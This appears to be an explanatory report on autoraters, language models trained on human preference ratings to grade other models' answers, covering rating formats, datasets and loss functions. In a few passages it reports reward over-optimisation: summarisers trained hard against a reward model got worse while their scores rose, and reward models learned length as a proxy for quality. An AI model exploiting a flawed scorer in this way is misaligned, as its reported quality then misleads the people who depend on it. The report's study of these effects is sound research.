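# Language-model autoraters trained on human preference ratings

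## What is an autorater trained on human ratings?

An autorater is a language model that grades the outputs of other models in place of a human rater. Developers often need such grades, for instance to find out whether a new version of a chatbot answers better than the old one. Human raters are slow and cost money, and a developer who changes a model every week cannot wait for new human ratings each time. One solution is to collect human ratings once and fine-tune a language model on them. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on narrower data, in this case until the model can predict how a human would rate a new answer.

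*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to the answers of many language models. A user asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older open model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so it would be wise to check a recent source. The human rater chose GPT-4's answer. The prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice make up one training example.

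To learn from this comparison, a model reads the prompt with the Zuma answer and produces a number, then does the same with the Ramaphosa answer. Suppose the numbers are 0.9 for Zuma and 0.4 for Ramaphosa. The human preferred the Ramaphosa answer, so the training procedure adjusts the model's weights slightly to raise the Ramaphosa number and lower the Zuma number. After tens of thousands of such examples, the model can put two new answers in the order that a human would probably choose.

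The record contains the rater's choice but not the reason for it. The Ramaphosa answer was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, and a model can learn to treat any of these features as a sign of a good answer. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a model of this kind on comparisons of summaries and found that it favoured longer ones. When people had edited a summary to make it both better and shorter, the model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while human raters chose it 76.4% of the time.

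### Prompted judges, reward models and generative autoraters

A developer can choose among three kinds of system to judge the two South Africa answers automatically. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the field in the same way.

The quickest kind of autorater to set up is a prompted judge, a general-purpose model that is given only instructions, with no further training. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the method. In the pairwise version, the judge receives an instruction, a question and two answers, and writes a verdict of A, B or a tie, with an explanation. GPT-4's verdicts matched those of human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as human raters matched each other. Nobody had trained GPT-4 on ratings for this job, but human preferences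 had still shaped it indirectly, because chat models of that type are trained on human feedback before release. Zheng and colleagues offer this as a reason why the method works.

A reward model takes in a prompt and one answer, and outputs a single number. Its builders start from a language model and replace the final layer, which normally predicts the next word, with a linear head. The head computes a weighted sum of the numbers the network uses to represent the text it has just read (4,096 of them in a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters). To compare two answers, one runs the model on each and subtracts the scores. If the training data are comparisons, the scores have no natural zero, because adding ten to all of them would not change their order. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their model's scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

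A generative autorater still writes text. Given a prompt with one or two answers, it sometimes writes just the letter of the better answer and sometimes gives an argument first. It works like a prompted judge, except that its builders have changed its weights by training on human ratings. The model that Chen and colleagues built lists criteria that suit the case, says which answer does better on each or whether they tie, and then names a winner. This gives a reader more to inspect than a number, though the written reasons may have little to do with the verdict. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues further trained a model that already wrote such evaluations, rewarding it only for naming the winner that the dataset marked as preferred. Its accuracy on the winner rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but its accuracy on the separate criteria, which they checked against evaluations derived from people's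 written feedback, fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

The literature uses these terms loosely. *RewardBench* (2024), which introduced a widely used test of reward models, reserves "generative reward modeling" for judgements that feed into training and uses "LLM-as-a-judge" for the general technique. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) applies "autorater" to judges built on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a light general-purpose model chosen for its price and throughput. In this report, "autorater" means a model fine-tuned on human ratings, whether it outputs a number or text, unless the word "prompted" comes before it.

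### Comparisons, scores and agreement

Raters, human or machine, mostly judge answers in one of two ways. In a pairwise comparison, the rater judges which of two answers to the same prompt is better. In pointwise scoring, the rater judges one answer alone and gives it a number (such as four out of five for helpfulness) or a category (such as yes or no for whether a summary contains anything that is not in the article). An autorater can be trained on one form of judgement and produce the other. The reward model in the South Africa example learns from comparisons and then scores answers one at a time.

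Agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. With two options and no ties, random guessing would agree about 50% of the time. An agreement figure means little unless one knows how often two humans agree on the same items. People disagree with each other too, so a figure in the sixties may be close to the best anyone could do. Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters on summaries of Reddit posts and then tested it on summaries of news articles. It agreed with the human labelers 66.5% of the time, and the labelers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time.

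Work on translation often reports Kendall's tau instead. In its simplest form, tau is the number of pairs that a metric puts in the same order as the human raters, minus the number it puts in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. A tau of 0.6 therefore means that the metric agrees with the raters on 80 pairs for every 20 on which it disagrees.

Any such figure should come from a held-out test, which uses only items that played no part in training. Otherwise the model may only be reproducing verdicts it has memorised. It is hard to keep training and test items apart. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) examined ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from a Reddit forum for plain explanations. At least 81% of the questions in the validation set, which developers use to check their models, also appeared in paraphrased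 form in the training set. A stricter test holds out whole tasks. *Foundational Autoraters* (Vu, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) tested its autoraters on twelve benchmarks, eleven of which were not used in training.

### Why counting shared words fails

The older way to grade text by machine is to measure how much of a human-written reference answer reappears in the machine's answer. BLEU, developed for translation, counts matching runs of words, usually up to four words long. ROUGE is a family of measures developed for summarisation. The best-known one for long answers, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. BLEU and ROUGE take little compute, but they rest on the assumption that a good answer will use many of the same words as the reference.

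That assumption fails for conversation. In an example from *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016), a speaker suggests going to see a movie. The reference reply turns the idea down and proposes something active. The machine's reply, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!", is sensible but gets a BLEU score of 0 because it has no word in common with the reference. Over a sample of Twitter conversations, the four-word version of BLEU correlated with human ratings at 0.34, and ROUGE at 0.12. On technical chats among Ubuntu users, neither measure showed a detectable correlation. When the researchers split their human judges into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95, so disagreement among the judges does not explain the weak results.

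Worthless text can also score high when answers are long. Krishna and colleagues copied each ELI5 question five times and submitted the result as an answer. These answers scored 20.0 on ROUGE-L, while RAG, a system that looks up documents before it writes, scored 16.1. Their own system scored 24.4, compared with 21.2 for the longest human-written answers, but people who compared the two preferred the human answers by 68% to 14%.

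ROUGE-L correlates poorly with human ratings mainly on open-ended questions. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) collected human ratings of answers from seven models and computed the ratings' correlation with ROUGE-L for each model separately. The correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.75 on factual questions with closed answers, but only from −0.14 to 0.29 on open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers. On the same open-ended questions, the correlations for GPT-4 prompted with detailed criteria ranged from 0.55 to 0.84.

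Counting shared words also becomes less useful as models improve. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with their labelers about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from ordinary supervised models. On pairs from their better models, which they had trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, the level expected by chance. Their reward models still agreed with the labelers 62% of the time on those pairs.

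### From translation metrics to general autoraters

Machine translation had human ratings early, because an annual competition, WMT, collects them. In *BLEURT*, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) added a linear layer to BERT, a small language model of the time, and fine-tuned it to predict the human rating of a candidate sentence given a reference. A few thousand ratings are not much to learn from, so they first trained BERT on about 6.5 million altered versions of passages from Wikipedia. On the 2017 competition data, BLEURT reached an average tau of 0.625, compared with 0.324 for BLEU. COMET (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) also takes in the source text, and has separate versions trained on different kinds of human judgement. The version trained on pairs of translations, one judged better than the other, did best in seven of eight language pairs translating from English. It was also the only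 version trained on earlier years of the competition that supplied the test, so the form of the ratings may not fully explain its better results.

BLEURT and COMET both need a human reference. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) had already avoided this need for summaries by training a scoring function on human ratings of 2,500 summaries. The function reads only the article and the summary. The same work used the scores to train a summariser by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and shifts towards those that score well. Stiennon and colleagues did this on a larger scale, with nearly 65,000 comparisons, and reward models of their type became a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure used to train chat assistants. From 2023 on, researchers built autoraters that each covered many tasks. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned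 the open chat model Vicuna on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots, and Vu and colleagues trained their FLAMe models on more than five million human judgements from 102 tasks. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), builders of generative judges first used prompting, then supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce given text, and more recently reinforcement learning.

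### Measuring models and training them

Autoraters have two uses, and the scores must meet different requirements in each. In RLHF, the score is a training signal, and another model is trained to produce answers that score higher. If the autorater overrates some kinds of answers, this training tends to produce more of them. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisers with increasing amounts of optimisation against an early version of their reward model. Labelers judged that the summaries improved at first and then got worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

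The other use, and the main concern here, is measuring which of two models people would prefer, and by how much. Both reward models and generative autoraters can do this. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) describes an example from Arena, a platform that ranks chatbots by human votes. Human votes on a new model arrive slowly, but a reward model that Arena has trained can supply votes immediately and give a preliminary win rate. Every older model has both a human win rate and an autorater win rate, so an analyst can use the usual gap between them to judge how much to trust the new figure. This assumes that the new model resembles the old ones in the ways that affect the autorater's votes, which is plausible as long as its developers have not tuned it to score well with the same autorater.

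## What do human ratings look like, and how do they become training examples?

Visitors to Arena can vote for one of two answers or for a tie. Other projects ask raters for scores, yes-or-no judgments, or written reasons. An autorater can learn only what the rating format allows raters to record.

### The forms a rating can take

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk, and three models reply. Answer A is "About ten minutes." Answer B is "About ten minutes, then cool it in cold water so that it peels easily." Answer C is "Three minutes."

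| Form of rating | What a rater might record | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | B is better than A | How much better, and whether the rater was guessing |
| Choice with a tie option | A and B tie | Whether both are good or both are bad |
| Graded preference | B is slightly better than A | Whether either answer is any good |
| Score for each attribute | A: correctness 5 of 5, helpfulness 4 of 5 | Which of two answers with equal scores is better |
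| Yes/no classification | Does C give a correct time? No | Everything except that one property |
| Ranking of several answers | B, then A, then C | That C is far behind A, while A is close to B |
| Written explanation | "Both times are right, but B also helps with peeling." | A fixed scale on which to count or average verdicts |

In a forced choice, a rater who sees no difference between responses A and B must still pick one, and the data records that guess the same way as a considered judgement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so that every rater must favor one response. The team that used the eight-point scale still reduced each rating to a winner and a loser before training its reward model.

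How strongly raters state a preference also depends partly on their habits. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 graded comparisons through two companies. Raters from one company mostly called an answer "better", while raters from the other, who handled the multilingual part, rated many more pairs as close to a tie. The first company may have trained its raters to give firmer judgements, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the answers differed less. The data cannot separate these explanations, and a model trained on these ratings without adjustment will learn some of the difference between the companies.

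A developer can turn scores into comparisons. For UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored answers, a common method is to take the answer with the highest score and pair it with a random lower-scoring one. The reverse does not work, because "B is better than A" gives no score for either. If a rater compares answer C with "thirty seconds", C wins, and the training data will then contain a wrong answer marked as preferred. (HelpSteer2-Preference, an earlier dataset, has both scores and comparisons for the same answers.)

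Rankings save reading time. A ranking of *k* answers contains *k*(*k* − 1)/2 comparisons, so a rater who orders six answers supplies 15 pairs. But the pairs overlap, so misreading one answer can affect all five pairs that contain it.

### One record, from instructions to label

One record in NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* begins with a request for a small JavaScript program that reads some text, reverses the order of the words, reverses the letters of each word, and then inserts the word's first letter between each pair of letters. Response 1 does all of this, using the first letter of the reversed word, though the request is unclear about whether to use that or the original first letter. Response 2 reverses the words and letters but doesn't insert the extra letters.

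Three to five people judged each pair independently. They either chose one of six scores, from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to 3 ("Response 2 is much better") with no zero, or declared that neither response was valid. They also justified the choice in a sentence or two. They could use a search engine to check facts, but not a language model. For code, their instructions were to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness.

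Instructions like these shape what an autorater learns. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the code comparisons alone and tested it on JudgeBench, where only the correctness of a program counts. It chose the correct program 54.8% of the time, barely above chance. A reward model trained only on the science and mathematics comparisons chose correctly 66.7% of the time on the same items. Wang and colleagues suspect that the raters' attention to style explains the poor result.

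The JavaScript record has three votes: −1, −3 and −2. To combine votes, Wang and colleagues first discarded any record that a rater had called invalid. They then kept the three votes closest to one another and dropped the record if those three differed by more than two points. The JavaScript votes differ by exactly two, so the record stayed in the dataset. Its average is −2, which means "Response 1 is better". Records whose average rounds to zero, such as one with votes of −1, 1 and 1, are in the published dataset, but the researchers left them out when training reward models.

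This procedure makes the raters appear to agree more than they did. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for the finished dataset (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1). They attribute that figure partly to the filtering and partly to strict recruitment and quality control.

The written feedback on Response 1 reveals disagreements that the −2 label doesn't show. One person called the code fully correct, another thought it inserted the wrong letter, and a third complained that it failed to reverse the words, although it clearly does reverse them. Written explanations contain more information than votes, but they also contain mistakes that a developer has to find by reading them.

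In the last step before reward-model training, a function in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* converts each record into a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. It uses only the sign of the label, so −1 and −3 produce the same training example, although some training losses can use the strength of the preference. If the label is zero, the function logs a warning and uses Response 1 as both the chosen and the rejected answer, so the pair contains no information about which answer is better.

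### How FLAMe turns ratings into text

A generative autorater needs the whole record as text, including the verdict. In the most detailed case, FLAMe, Vu and colleagues took all 5.3 million human judgements from datasets that other researchers had released under permissive licences, including Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons and votes from Chatbot Arena. They arranged the judgements into 102 tasks, each combining one source of data with one set of criteria. The original HelpSteer dataset, for instance, supplies several tasks because it has separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

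More than half of the collection is pairwise comparisons and pointwise scores. The rest is classifications and open-ended items, such as explanations of why one answer is better. Some of the "human judgements" are labels that come from how an example was made rather than from a rater's opinion. For coding, Vu and colleagues paired correct programs with buggy ones and trained the model to pick the correct one. They also added some ordinary questions with human-written answers to preserve the model's general ability to follow instructions.

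Every training example has three blocks, labeled INSTRUCTIONS, CONTEXT and EVALUATION. In one example, the instructions are to say whether an article supports everything in a summary and to explain the answer. The context is an article about a London council's plan to sell a Henry Moore sculpture, followed by a summary that describes the sculpted woman as sitting on a concrete plinth. The evaluation is "No", with the explanation that the article never mentions a plinth. The model receives the first two blocks as input and learns to write the third. Because the instructions are part of the input, a developer can later write new ones for a task that was not in the training data.

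Preparing each dataset took three to four hours. This meant reading the original paper, asking its authors about anything unclear, finding the fields that held the human ratings, and writing the task's instructions, which followed those given to the original raters where available. The published list has 55 entries, which implies around 165 to 220 hours of work. That is far less work than collecting millions of ratings, but it depends on other people having already collected them.

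The datasets differ greatly in size, and a few large ones could have crowded out the rest. Vu and colleagues therefore sampled each task in proportion to its number of examples, but counted no task as having more than 2^16, or 65,536. Take one task with a million examples and another with 5,000. Without the cap, the model would see the large task 200 times as often as the small one. With the cap, it sees the large task about 13 times as often. (A later variant of FLAMe used hand-set weights instead.)

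FLAMe's training ran for 30,000 steps with 32 examples in each, or 960,000 examples in total. That is fewer than one in five of the 5.3 million judgements in the collection.

### Showing each pair in both orders

A generative autorater that compares two answers has to read one of them first, and this can affect its verdict. The usual remedy is swap augmentation, which means adding each training pair a second time with the answers in reverse order and the label flipped. In FLAMe's three blocks, the JavaScript record would give these two examples:

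| Block | Original order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| INSTRUCTIONS | Which response is more helpful, A or B? Give a choice and an explanation. | The same |
| CONTEXT | The JavaScript request. Response A: the program that inserts the letters. Response B: the program that leaves them out. | The JavaScript request. Response A: the program that leaves the letters out. Response B: the program that inserts them. |
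| EVALUATION | Choice: A. Explanation: A inserts the extra letters and B does not. | Choice: B. Explanation: B inserts the extra letters and A does not. |

When the two answers in a pair are swapped, the explanation has to change along with the choice, or the model will learn to praise one answer and pick the other. A graded label changes sign, so −2 becomes 2. Once every pair appears in both orders, the first answer wins exactly as often as the second, so a model gains nothing in training by favouring a position.

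In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) measured the effect of swap augmentation on a judge with 7 billion parameters and 3,500 training examples. Without it, the judge gave the same verdict in both orders for 73.5% of pairs, favoured whichever answer came first for 19.8%, and favoured whichever came second for 6.7%. With it, consistency rose to 78.9%, and the share that favoured the first answer fell to 15.3%. Agreement with the reference verdicts rose only from 75.9% to 76.5%. Swap augmentation needs no new judgements, but the flipped copies teach a model much less about quality than new judgements do. Training on 10,000 examples without the swap raised agreement to 78.9% and gave almost the same consistency, 78.3%.

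Even with swap augmentation, the judge's verdict changed on about a fifth of the pairs when the answers were swapped. A developer can also run a judge twice, once in each order, and record a tie when the verdicts conflict. This doubles the computation and hides the bias without removing it. Reward models that score one answer at a time avoid this order bias.

### Who writes the labels

Zhu and colleagues trained JudgeLM on verdicts from GPT-4. They collected answers to 105,000 questions from 11 open models, then had GPT-4 score random pairs of answers and give its reasons. The 100,000 results they used for training cost about $4,000, or four cents each. Humans judged answers only at the end, when the researchers checked and re-annotated the 5,000 validation examples themselves. JudgeLM therefore learns to predict GPT-4's verdicts, and it learns human preferences only as far as those verdicts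 match them.

Vu and colleagues excluded model-written labels from FLAMe for two reasons. These labels can be wrong, and training on them can reinforce the biases and false claims of the model that wrote them. There was also a legal problem, because providers of commercial models often forbid customers to use the outputs to build competing models. Wang and colleagues add that GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it.

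JudgeLM's data support the worry about errors. When Zhu and colleagues reversed the order of the answers, GPT-4 changed its verdict on about one pair in seven. On most examples, its scores also changed when it was given a reference answer. A student model that copied these labels perfectly would copy these faults too.

But a student does not copy its teacher perfectly, and it can score higher than the teacher. The largest JudgeLM, with 33 billion parameters, was more consistent across the two orders than GPT-4 (91.4% against 85.8%). On a separate test set with human labels, from an earlier judge called PandaLM, it agreed with people 75.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. One possible reason is that training on many examples averages out some of the teacher's random errors. It would not remove an error that the teacher makes every time, such as a bias towards its own style. The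 PandaLM comparison is also loose, because Zhu and colleagues took GPT-4's figure from the PandaLM paper instead of running GPT-4 themselves.

Recent work often takes verdicts from people and explanations from models, because written explanations by human raters are expensive. For *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) compiled datasets with verdicts from humans and, for some skills, from models. They then had an open model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, write 20 evaluations of each item. Evaluations whose verdicts matched the label became good examples, and the rest became bad ones. They trained their SFR-Judge models on 680,000 pairs, most of them made this way, to produce evaluations more like the good examples than the bad.

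The weakness of this method is that it checks only the verdict against the label. With two answers to choose from, an evaluation based on poor reasoning will still pick the right winner about half the time, and it then enters the training data as an example of good judgement. Chen and colleagues found that rewarding the verdict alone made judgements on the separate criteria less accurate, which suggests that this is a real danger. SFR-Judge's developers also trained on verdicts without explanations, but they did so because only a few words in a long evaluation decide the outcome, which makes the training signal for those words weak.

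Other builders leave people almost entirely out of the labelling. *Praetor* (Leng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write criteria, reference answers, critiques and verdicts for about 947,000 training examples in Chinese and English. Two models judged each item, and the researchers dropped items on which the scores differed. Human reviewers then graded a sample of 100 critiques with their verdicts, giving them an average of 2.76 out of 3. That is some reassurance, but the reviewers were grading finished verdicts and may have accepted some that they would not have reached themselves.

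In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built 16,000 training examples from records in the style of JudgeLM's, adding explicit criteria and reasoning. They varied features such as answer order, length and formatting so the judge would learn to ignore them. They also set aside a benchmark of about 1,000 items from the same process. People checked the benchmark's structure and looked for leaks from the training data, but did not re-annotate the verdicts. A high score on the benchmark therefore shows agreement with the labels the process produced, and only the tests on PandaLM's human-labelled set directly measure agreement with people.

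More than 6,400 people supplied the judgements in HelpSteer3-Preference, one of the largest recent public datasets of human preferences. Raters needed a relevant degree for the science part, work experience in software for the code part and fluency in the language for the multilingual part. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the exact balance of human and AI preference data behind the leading developers' latest models is unknown.

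## What is the autorater trained to predict, and with what loss?

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's prediction is on one training example. At each step, the training procedure works out how every weight affects the loss and changes the weights slightly to reduce it. The choice of loss therefore determines what counts as a wrong judgement and how much worse one mistake is than another. An autorater can be trained on a record such as the JavaScript comparison to predict which response wins, what score each response deserves, or the text of an evaluation that ends in the right verdict.

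### Predicting the winner

The usual loss for comparisons comes from the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how people choose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the derivation. Suppose that every answer has a strength *p*, a positive number, and that an answer's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the combined strength:

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

An answer three times as strong as its rival wins three times in four. A network's output can be negative, so one writes each strength as e^r, where the reward *r* can be any number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_i) then gives

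P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

The function σ is the logistic function, or sigmoid. It turns 0 into a probability of 0.5, large positive numbers into probabilities near 1, and large negative numbers into probabilities near 0.

Training looks for the weights that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is the product of the separate ones. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns a quantity to maximise into one to minimise. Each pair therefore contributes

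loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

In the JavaScript record, the raters preferred Response 1. Suppose the reward model gives Response 1 a reward of 1.2 and Response 2 a reward of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the probability of the raters' choice is 0.69 and the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the two rewards were exchanged, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training raises the preferred response's reward and lowers the other's, and the size of the correction is one minus the probability that the model gave to the raters' choice. With the original rewards, that is 0.31. A pair has almost no effect if the model already gives the raters' choice a probability of 0.98.

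This loss ignores how strongly the raters preferred the winner. Their label for the JavaScript record was −2, "Response 1 is better", and a developer can put that strength, *m* = 2, into the formula in two ways. For the chat model Llama 2, Meta subtracted it inside the sigmoid, as a margin:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

The difference of 0.8 becomes −1.2, and the loss rises to 1.46. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, multiplied by the strength instead:

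loss = −m log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

This gives 0.74, twice the plain loss. The two versions differ most once the model already has the pair in the right order:

| Reward difference | Plain loss | Margin, m = 2 | Multiplier, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.37 | 1.46 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

The margin loss treats one step on the raters' scale as one point of reward, so an answer rated "better" should lead by at least two points. At a lead of exactly two, the Bradley-Terry model already gives the preferred answer an 88% chance of being chosen, but the margin loss is still 0.69, the same as the loss without a margin when both answers have equal rewards. Training therefore pushes the rewards further apart, and their difference no longer reliably predicts how often people would choose each answer.

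The multiplier has the same effect as putting the pair into the training data twice. It sets no target for the difference, and assumes only that one "better" pair deserves as much weight as two "slightly better" pairs. That seems the safer assumption when groups of raters differ in how readily they call an answer "better". HelpSteer2-Preference also reports tests in which the multiplier gave a more accurate reward model than the margin. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after finding that it helped less with more training data.

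For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, OpenAI had raters rank four to nine answers to each prompt. The pairs from one ranking overlap, and when OpenAI scattered these pairs through the training data, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it learned the particular examples too closely. OpenAI therefore put all the pairs from a prompt into the same batch and averaged their losses.

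Another loss, based on the Plackett-Luce model, treats the ranking as a series of choices, first the best answer of all and then the best of those that remain. Suppose the three answers about boiling an egg, which a rater ranked B, A, C, have rewards of 1.2 for B, 0.4 for A and −1.0 for C. The chance that B comes first is e^1.2 divided by the sum of all three exponentials, or 64%. The chance that A then beats C is 80%. Multiplying the two gives the whole ranking a probability of 51%, and the loss is the negative natural log of that probability, 0.67. With two answers, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

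### Predicting a score

If raters scored each answer separately, a model can learn to output the score itself. The standard loss is the squared error, where *y* is the human score:

loss = (r − y)²

With squared error, if people scored an answer 4, an output of 3.2 gives a loss of 0.64 and an output of 1 gives a loss of 9. Wang and colleagues used this loss to train two reward models on HelpSteer2. One had five outputs, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the other was trained on helpfulness alone. They then started Bradley-Terry training from the helpfulness model, because a model with a newly added output layer begins with a high loss.

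Unlike a Bradley-Terry reward, a score learned by regression is tied to the raters' scale, so 3.2 means the same thing for an answer about eggs as for one about JavaScript. But regression assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, so predicting 2 when the rating is 1 is exactly as bad as predicting 4 when the rating is 3.

When raters give an answer different scores, predicting the average score minimises squared error. For scores of 2, 4 and 4, that is 3.33. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that predicting the average also maximises the Pearson correlation with the scores, a common test of such models. This correlation is 1 when predictions and scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relation. The result is useful because training needs a loss for each answer, and correlation can only be computed over a set of answers.

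For yes/no labels, a sigmoid converts the model's output into a probability *q* of "yes". The loss is −log *q* if the human label is "yes" and −log(1 − *q*) if it is "no".

### Predicting a written verdict

A generative autorater keeps the output layer of an ordinary language model. For each token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or part of one), this layer computes a number called a logit. To get probabilities, one raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Supervised fine-tuning then uses token cross-entropy, which adds up the losses for the tokens of the target text:

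loss = −[log p(first token) + log p(second token) + …]

Each probability depends on the prompt and on the target tokens that come before.

Suppose the target is a single token, A or B, and ignore the rest of the vocabulary for a moment. If z_A and z_B are the logits, then

p(A) = e^(z_A) / (e^(z_A) + e^(z_B)) = σ(z_A − z_B)

The algebra is the same as for Bradley-Terry, with logits in place of rewards. If z_A is 5.1, z_B is 4.3 and the raters chose A, the difference is again 0.8, the probability 0.69 and the loss 0.37. Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's representation of the text, so the difference between two logits is also a weighted sum. Passing a weighted sum through a sigmoid to predict one of two labels is logistic regression. Unlike ordinary logistic regression, fine-tuning changes the numbers being summed as well as their weights.

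Because the loss is computed over the whole vocabulary, it includes one more term, the negative logarithm of the total probability on A and B. This term trains the model to answer with A or B, and it falls to nearly zero once the model does so reliably.

### Why separate scores cannot form a cycle

The two losses are nearly the same, but their models take different inputs. A reward model scores each answer separately, with a single number. Its preferences are therefore transitive, meaning that if B scores above A and A scores above C, B must score above C. The Bradley-Terry model also determines the strength of that last preference, because differences in reward add up. If B has a 69% chance of beating A, and A has an 80% chance of beating C, then B has a 90% chance of beating C.

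A model that reads both answers together computes a separate logit difference for each pair, and its design doesn't require these differences to be consistent with each other. It can rate a thorough answer above a short one, the short one above a friendly one, and the friendly one above the thorough one, if a different quality stands out in each comparison.

People also sometimes choose in cycles, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. An autorater that gives each answer a single score cannot reproduce those choices, however much data it is trained on, but one that reads both answers together can. However, a developer who wants to know which of ten chatbots is best cannot rank them from a cycle without a further rule, such as counting wins. Single scores always produce a ranking, so they are often convenient for this purpose, even where they misrepresent some raters.

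### When the verdict is a number

Token cross-entropy works less well when the written verdict is a score from 1 to 5, because it treats the digits as five unrelated labels. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) point out in *TRACT* that the loss penalises a model that should write 1 as much for leaning towards 2 as for leaning towards 5.

Take two answers, one that deserves a 4 and one that deserves a 1, and suppose the autorater reads both as a 5. In each case it puts a probability of 0.8 on the token "5" and 0.2 on the right digit. The cross-entropy is −log 0.2, or 1.61, both times, although the second mistake is far worse. The remedy is to compute the average of the digits, weighted by their probabilities, and to apply squared error to that:

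expected score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 5 × p(5)

loss = (expected score − y)²

The answer that deserves a 4 has an expected score of 4.8 and a loss of 0.64. The answer that deserves a 1 has an expected score of 4.2 and a loss of 10.24.

An earlier method, RAFT, trains on scores without explanations, using the squared error of the model's expected score. TRACT adds this loss to ordinary cross-entropy on an explanation and a score. The cross-entropy is still useful because squared error alone can be zero for a bad prediction. If people scored an answer 3, a model that puts half its probability on 1 and half on 5 has no squared error, because its expected score is also 3.

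TRACT trains in two stages. In the first, a model learns from explanations and scores that GPT-4 wrote. That model then writes its own explanation and score for every training item. In the second stage, TRACT trains a fresh copy of the starting model on these explanations, paired with the original scores instead of the model's own. It uses the model's explanations because an autorater in use has to base its score on its own explanation, which may be quite different from one by GPT-4.

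Chiang and colleagues tested TRACT on Mistral-7B, a small open model, and averaged the Pearson correlation over four sets of scored answers. Without explanations, replacing cross-entropy with the squared-error loss raised the correlation from 0.488 to 0.623. With explanations, cross-entropy reached 0.557 and TRACT reached 0.650. Leaving out TRACT's second stage lowered its correlation by 0.094, to about the level of cross-entropy with explanations. So the squared-error loss helped a model that explains its scores only when the model was trained on its own explanations.

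GPT-4 supplied all the training scores and at least some of the test scores, so the experiment is good evidence that this loss suits numerical labels but weaker evidence about agreement with people. Builders can also improve an autorater slightly without retraining it by using the expected score instead of the most likely digit. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, this raised the average correlation of Prometheus-2-7B, an existing open judge, from 0.591 to 0.607.

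### When the explanation swamps the verdict

A long explanation also makes the verdict a very small part of the loss. Suppose an evaluation is 300 tokens long, the last token is the verdict, and the average loss per token is 0.5, for a total of 150. If the model goes from guessing between two verdicts to being almost certain of the correct one, the total falls by about 0.7, or less than half a percent. The model can reduce the loss much more by imitating the phrasing of the other 299 tokens.

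For this reason, Wang and colleagues gave only a verdict, with no explanation, in 15% of the training pairs for SFR-Judge. When they left those pairs out of the training of an otherwise similar model with 8 billion parameters, its average accuracy on seven sets of comparisons fell from 80.9% to 76.3%, even though the model still wrote explanations in the test. In the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments, a model that learned only the verdict was also more accurate than one that learned to write the raters' justifications as well.

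### Learning from good and bad judgements

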